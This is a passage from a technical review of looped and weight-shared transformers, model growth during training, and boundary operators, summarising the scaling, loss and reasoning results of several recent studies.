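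Sharing helps here because it moves the starting point closer to the true weights. With 120 examples, gradient descent can correct the weights in only 120 of 200 directions, so about 40% of the squared distance between the starting point and the true weights remains. If training starts from zero, the squared distance is about 200 × (1² + 1) = 400, which leaves an error of 160. The shared phase moves every weight close to one, which reduces the squared distance to about 200 and the final error to 80. If the true weights had averaged zero, sharing would not have helped.

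Yang and colleagues also proved that a deep linear network can train faster with shared weights than with separate ones, by a factor equal to its number of layers. However, this speed-up comes from the different starting weights of the two networks they compared. Every layer of the shared network starts as the identity matrix, while the other network starts with one layer at zero. For the targets in the theorem, a network with separate weights that also started from identity matrices would receive the same gradient in every layer and learn just as fast.

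In experiments with BERT, sharing weights across layers at first and then letting them diverge gave better models in fewer training steps. The best results often came from sharing for only the first 10% of training. The finished model has separate weights in every layer, so it avoids ALBERT's permanent loss of expressiveness.

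## Looped models and models that gain layers during training

A looped transformer applies one block of layers several times in a single forward pass, so it gains depth without gaining parameters. Model growth saves compute by starting training with few layers and adding more partway through. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) tested both methods in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. On fresh text, looping made their models slightly less efficient and growth made them more efficient. When the models made ten passes over the same small dataset, looping became an advantage.

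### The prelude, the core and the coda

Chen and colleagues divided their models into three stages. The prelude is a group of layers that turns each token into a vector e. The core is a second group, which the model applies K times, and the coda is a third group, which produces the predictions. With P, C and D layers in the three stages, a token passes through

P + K × C + D

layers. A looped model stores only P + C + D of them, because every pass through the core uses the same weights. For example, a model with two layers in the prelude, three in the core and three in the coda stores 8 layers. It runs 11 layers with two core passes and 17 with four.

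Before each core pass, and again before the coda, most of the models apply a boundary operator to the current vector h:

Norm(h) + αe

Here α is a constant that the group tuned. The first term returns the residual stream to a standard size, and the second adds a new copy of the prelude's output. Both steps counter the curse of depth, in which later layers have little effect because the stream has become much larger than their outputs. Suppose again that each layer adds a variance of one. After 24 layers the stream has a variance of 25, so the next layer contributes 1/26 of the total, or 3.8%. If the operator first rescales the stream to a variance of one and adds an independent αe that also has a variance of one, the next layer contributes a third.

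A standard Pre-Norm model can't in general reproduce this step, because it doesn't normalise the stream itself between layers. So the operator may change what a model can express as well as how easily it trains.

The two terms together lower the loss much more than either does alone. In 11-layer models with separate weights in every layer, the loss was 3.277 without the operator, 3.278 with only the normalisation, 3.269 with only the added αe, and 3.256 with both. Leaving out only the step that adds e again before the coda, as earlier looped models did, raised the loss to 3.273.

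### What sharing, the operator and growth each contribute

Chen and colleagues trained each design at a series of sizes, using up to about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations per model. They then calculated how many times as much computation a standard transformer would need to reach the same loss. In the table, the layer and parameter counts are for models with a width of 1,024, while the multipliers come from the whole series.

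| Design | Layers run | Stored parameters | Multiplier at 10¹⁸ operations | Multiplier at 10²⁰ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 210 million | 1 | 1 |
| Standard with the operator | 8 | 210 million | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Two separate cores, no operator | 11 | 240 million | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| One shared core used twice | 11 | 210 million | 1.10 | 1.26 |
| Two separate cores | 11 | 240 million | 1.19 | 1.34 |
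| Shared core, growing from two passes to four | 11, then 17 | 210 million | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Separate cores, growing from two to four | 11, then 17 | 320 million | 1.30 | 1.55 |

The last four designs use the operator. Most of the multipliers for shared cores follow from the reported ratios between shared and separate cores.

Sharing weights increased the computation needed by a roughly constant factor. A model with a shared core needed 1.08 times as much computation as one with separate cores at the smallest budget and 1.06 times as much at the largest. For the models that grew, the factors were 1.16 and 1.14. We would expect some increase on fresh text, because a model with separate cores can match the shared one by giving each core the same weights, and it has little opportunity to overfit. Using a shared core twice was also barely better than using it once with the operator. When the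 group could choose the model's size, the best number of passes was between one and two at every budget.

The operator's gain, by contrast, grew with scale, from 1.12 to 1.25 times, probably because the larger models were also deeper. With depth fixed at 11 layers and only width increased, the operator still helped, but its advantage no longer grew.

Measurements of effective depth support the same conclusion. The group used the logit lens to find the first layer whose prediction came within 2 nats of the final one. In 24-layer models trained with about 10²⁰ operations, this was layer 20 without the operator and layer 24 with it. The measure is rough because later layers can still improve a prediction that is already within 2 nats.

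Growing the models during training also helped, and the gain increased with scale. The models used two core passes for the first half to four fifths of training, then switched to four. In the shared version, the model ran the same core more times. In the other version, the researchers copied the two trained cores and let the copies change independently.

Starting with fewer layers saves computation. If the 11-layer model in the table grows to 17 layers after 70% of its training tokens, it runs 0.7 × 11 + 0.3 × 17 = 12.8 layers on average, 25% fewer than a model with 17 layers throughout. The saved computation can be used to train on more data. Chen and colleagues suggest that little is lost, because networks learn simple patterns first and need their full depth only later.

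Whether the extra depth helps depends on when it is added. For the same computation, models with four core passes from the start did worse than models with two, but models that grew from two to four during training did better than both. The grown models end with the same architecture as those with four passes throughout, so greater expressiveness can't explain their advantage over them. Growing to six or eight passes increased the effective depth further but did not consistently lower the loss.

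Running the finished looped models with eight passes instead of the four used in training raised the loss by 0.008 to 0.042 nats. Varying the number of passes during training removed most of this increase, but extra passes still brought no lasting improvement.

### Gains that widen with scale

To compare the trends, Chen and colleagues fitted the loss L after C operations of training with

L = E + A × (C / C₀)^(−γ)

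where E is the loss that remains at any budget, C₀ is a reference budget, and A and γ are constants. A larger A raises the whole curve above E, while a larger γ makes the loss fall faster. Most architectural improvements change only A, which saves the same fraction of computation at every scale.

If a standard model has the exponent γ₁ and a better design has γ₂, the better design needs computation in proportion to C^(γ₁/γ₂) to match a standard model trained with C. The multiplier, which is the ratio of C to the computation the better design needs, therefore grows in proportion to C^(1 − γ₁/γ₂). The fitted exponents were 0.1113 for standard models and 0.1168 for models with separate cores that grew, so the multiplier should rise by about 11% for every tenfold increase in computation. The measured multiplier rose from 1.30 to 1.55, or about 9% for every tenfold increase.

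The difference between the exponents is small, and it depends on E, which the group estimated from the standard models and used for every design. But one larger run supports the trend. A model that grew from 5 billion to 7.4 billion parameters, trained with 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, reached a loss 0.03 nats below the prediction. A standard model would have needed about 1.8 times as much computation to match it. The group projects that this multiplier would rise to 2.7 at 10²⁵ operations, but that is four orders of magnitude beyond the largest run.

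The 7.4-billion-parameter model also matched the estimated score of the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 22 tests, with about 20 times less computation. Most of this saving must come from better data and other changes since 2020, because the saving over a standard model under the same conditions is only a factor of 1.8.

### Settings that hide or exaggerate a gain

Chen and colleagues tuned each design separately. At a width of 1,024, the standard model reached a loss of 3.328, while the model with the operator reached 3.306 with its own settings and 3.314 with the settings tuned for the standard model. Reusing the standard settings therefore reduced the operator's measured advantage at that size by about a third. Across the series, the operator still helped with the reused settings, but its gain no longer widened with scale.

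Poorly chosen learning rates can also make the new designs look better than they are. As model size increased, the best learning rate fell faster for the standard design than for the others. According to the fitted rules, the best rate for a model with ten times as many parameters is about 16% of the original in the standard design and 25% in the design with the operator. Keeping the rate that worked at the smallest size therefore hurts large standard models most. At that fixed rate, the shared-core model that gained layers during training appeared to scale best, but it was less efficient than the separate-core version when both had suitable learning rates.

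### Ten epochs on the same text

The case for sharing weights changes when text is scarce. Chen and colleagues trained models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and up to 12 core passes on 100 million distinct tokens for ten epochs. They compared the results with two other ways of reaching about a billion training tokens.

| Distinct tokens | Epochs | Best number of core passes |
|---|---|---|
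| 1 billion | 1 | Between 1 and 2 |
| 250 million | 4 | Between 1 and 2 |
| 100 million | 10 | From 1.4 at the smallest budget to 6.7 at the largest |

With ten epochs and a fixed weight decay, loss eventually rose as models grew, regardless of the number of passes. More passes delayed this rise and reduced the minimum loss. At the largest budget, the best looped model's loss was 0.11 nats lower than that of a larger model with one core pass.

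Some of that gap comes from using the same weight decay for every model size, because larger models need stronger decay. With the decay tuned for each size, the larger models reached a loss of 3.40 after 7.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. A smaller model with added loops, and no further tuning, reached the same loss with 2.2 times less computation.

The best weight decay for models with one core pass rose steadily with size.

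| Stored layers | Parameters | Best weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 120 million | 0.4 |
| 8–10 | 210–330 million | 0.8 |
| 12–14 | 490–730 million | 1.2 |
| 16–18 | 1.0–1.4 billion | 1.6 |

Extra loops barely changed these values. An 8-layer model that uses its three core layers six times runs 23 layers, more than the largest model in the table, but its best decay stayed close to 0.8, the value for 8 stored layers. This suggests the risk of overfitting depends on how many parameters a model stores rather than how many layers it runs.

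### Sharing as a regulariser

A model with separate cores is at least as expressive as a looped model of the same depth and uses the same amount of computation. When Chen and colleagues compared the two on repeated text, the separate cores did slightly better at the two smallest budgets but worse at the three larger ones. Greater depth alone can't explain the advantage of looping at those larger budgets.

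Easier training is also an unlikely explanation. If sharing mainly helped gradient descent find good weights, it should have helped on fresh text too, but there it consistently required more computation. The two settings differed in how often the text repeated. Together with the weight decay results, this makes the experiment the strongest evidence in these cases that structure can regularise a transformer. The earlier comparisons of shared and separate weights mostly lacked this control, so they couldn't distinguish better generalisation from easier training as clearly.

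The likely reason is that a separate core can use its own weights to memorise details of one text, while changing a shared core affects every pass. Sharing therefore limits how much the model can memorise but not how many steps it can compute.

Besides weight sharing, the boundary operator helped, since looped models did worse without it. The best number of passes also tended to rise with compute when each pass had separate weights, so greater depth can help with repeated text even without sharing.

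The evidence is limited. The advantage appeared after ten epochs on 100 million tokens but not after four epochs on 250 million, and both datasets are tiny for language models. Tuning the weight decay for each model size reduced the shift towards more loops but did not remove it. The comparison with separate cores used a weight decay of 0.8 throughout, which may have been too weak for models with so many stored parameters.

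Training every model for ten epochs may also have favoured the smaller looped ones, because Kim and colleagues found that larger models tend to do best with fewer epochs. Tuning the number of epochs for each model could therefore reduce the measured advantage of looping.

### How much a second loop is worth

Shared layers were also worth less than separate ones in other experiments on fresh text. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, kept the depth at 20 layers and replaced more and more of the separate layers with repeated ones. The first two and last two layers always had their own weights. The table gives the extra loss compared with a model without loops with the same computing budget.

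| Times the core runs | Layers in the core | Parameters at equal width | Extra loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 61% | 0.03–0.06 |
| 4 | 4 | 41% | 0.05–0.08 |
| 8 | 2 | 31% | 0.09–0.12 |

More loops meant a higher loss at every budget. Learning rates are unlikely to be the cause, because the best rates were about the same for all four designs. Schwethelm and colleagues summarised the results by counting a core that runs r times as r^0.46 separate cores. A core that runs four times then counts as about 1.9 cores but uses as much computation as four. For example, a looped model with 410 million parameters performed about as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as an ordinary one with a billion.

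The exponent can vary with the design of the looped model. It rose to 0.65 when two parallel residual streams, a form of Hyper-Connections, carried information between loops. The model with two loops then matched or beat the ordinary one at some budgets, though the ordinary model did not get the same improvement.

A larger study found that a second loop is worth more than this. In nearly 600 training runs, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Truncate or Not?*, looped about half of each model's parameters. They fitted a value that levels off, so that T loops are worth

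exp(1.11 × (1 − T^(−1.26)))

separate cores. This gives 1.9 for two loops, 2.5 for four and 2.8 for eight, and it can never exceed about 3. Schwethelm and colleagues' formula gives only 1.4 for two loops. One possible reason for the difference is that the unlooped models in the larger study had only 8 to 16 layers, so they may have gained more from extra depth.

For a given amount of computation, models without loops performed best. Models with two loops came close and used less memory. A looped model with 344 million parameters reached a loss of 2.36, against 2.37 for an ordinary model with 471 million, but took 8% more computation to train. If the number of parameters is fixed, for example by a phone's memory, the best number of loops rises slowly with computation. Xiong and colleagues estimate that it eventually grows by a factor of about 1.7 for each tenfold increase in computation.

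Looping can also save computation on fresh text if the looped model keeps as many parameters as an ordinary one. This is possible in a mixture-of-experts model, where developers can add experts without increasing the computation per token. *SMELT* (2026) compared looped and ordinary mixture-of-experts models with up to 54 billion parameters, closely matching their computation, parameters and memory for keys and values. Running the middle half of the layers twice saved 6.8–18.0% of the training computation, and the advantage grew with scale. Looping may therefore have done worse in the other studies partly because the looped models had fewer parameters for the same computation.

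A related design runs all the layers again on an extra "thought token" between every two ordinary tokens. In *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026), this design recovered 67% of the gain from doubling the depth of a 16-layer model and 81% for a 20-layer one. The thought-token models had about 48% fewer parameters than the models with doubled depth.

### Better reasoning despite a higher loss

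The loss on web text may understate the value of loops. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) compared looped language models with ordinary ones of the same depth, all trained on 250 billion tokens. The ordinary 24-layer model had a billion parameters. The four sets of tests covered recall of memorised facts, questions about a supplied text, mathematical word problems, and simple puzzles such as finding d when a = 1, b = 2, c = a and d = b.

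| Model | Perplexity | Remembered facts | Questions about a text | Word problems | Simple puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 separate layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers, used once | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, used twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 layers, used once | 10.12 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 layers, used six times | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

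Both looped models had higher perplexity and recalled fewer facts than the 24-layer model, but they did better on the simple puzzles. The 12-layer looped model also did better on word problems. Looping reversed only about a third to a half of the increase in perplexity caused by storing fewer layers. Recalling facts seems to require many stored parameters, while solving the puzzles seems to depend more on how many steps the model can compute.

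The contrast was clearer on artificial tasks. A model that used a single layer once almost never added 32 three-digit numbers correctly, but using the layer 12 times raised its accuracy to 99.6%, almost as high as that of a model with 12 separate layers.

Saunshi and colleagues also got some of this benefit without giving up parameters. They kept 24 separate layers but added a term to the training loss that pushed corresponding layers in successive blocks of four towards similar weights. The term didn't change what the model could express, and perplexity barely changed, from 7.40 to 7.38. But the word-problem score rose from 29.3 to 36.4 and the puzzle score from 47.5 to 57.2, which suggests that the term gave the model a more useful inductive bias. A weaker version of the term improved word problems but lowered the puzzle score to 42.5, so the benefit depends on the term's strength.

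It is unclear how general the reasoning advantage is. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference between looped and ordinary models on word problems or simple puzzles. But they trained with less computation, and they suggest that training data with more reasoning might reveal a difference.

### Loop-like layers without shared weights

Adding layers during training can give ordinary models some of the structure of looped ones. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* studied two methods that repeatedly insert copies of four middle layers and then let all the weights change freely. MIDAS copies an existing block of four, while LIDAS copies the four layers closest to the exact middle. The table compares models with 24 layers and 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 400 billion tokens.

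| Training | Loss | Remembered facts | Word problems | Simple puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full depth throughout | 1.96 | 18.6 | 13.8 | 34.8 |
| Growth with MIDAS | 1.97 | 18.5 | 16.1 | 40.9 |
| Growth with LIDAS | 1.96 | 19.1 | 18.6 | 47.3 |

The grown models reached about the same loss with 23% less training compute, and did better on reasoning. All three models have the same architecture and nearly the same loss, so the difference in reasoning must come from training having taken a different path to a different solution, rather than from expressiveness or a failure to optimise that loss. At 360 million parameters, however, the gains on word problems were small, and MIDAS did worse than ordinary training on the puzzles until the models were trained further on mathematical text.

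The later layers contributed more in the grown models than in the ordinary model. On one of the puzzles, the researchers used the output of each layer to predict the answer. The ordinary model came close to its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving until the last layer.

The middle layers had also formed repeating blocks. Swapping two neighbouring blocks of four layers did relatively little harm to the grown models but much more to the ordinary one. Reversing the order of four layers did far more damage, especially when it mixed layers from two blocks. So each layer seems to have a particular role within its block, and the blocks seem to perform similar operations. This resembles a looped model, although training could have made every layer different.

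### Up to 128 layers at a fixed width

Three of the four researchers on Chen and colleagues' team work at Q Labs, which has also tested the operator in much deeper models. In *Computational depth is all you need*, Vegesna and Dahal (2026) kept the width fixed and applied the operator after every 8 layers. Their language models, trained on a billion tokens, kept improving with greater depth up to 128 layers, more than most leading models have.

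This shows that 128 layers need not be too many, but it doesn't show that they are a good use of computation. At the same width and number of tokens, the layers of a 128-layer model take about 16 times as much computation as those of an 8-layer model. When Chen and colleagues compared models at equal computation, doubling depth relative to width brought no consistent further gain, even with the operator.

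Vegesna and Dahal report that very deep networks failed to train properly without the boundary operator. In Srivastava and Kanan's experiments, however, some designs without it kept improving well beyond 128 layers. The depth at which training fails therefore depends on the width, the learning rate and other settings, and the boundary operator is only one of several ways to increase that depth.
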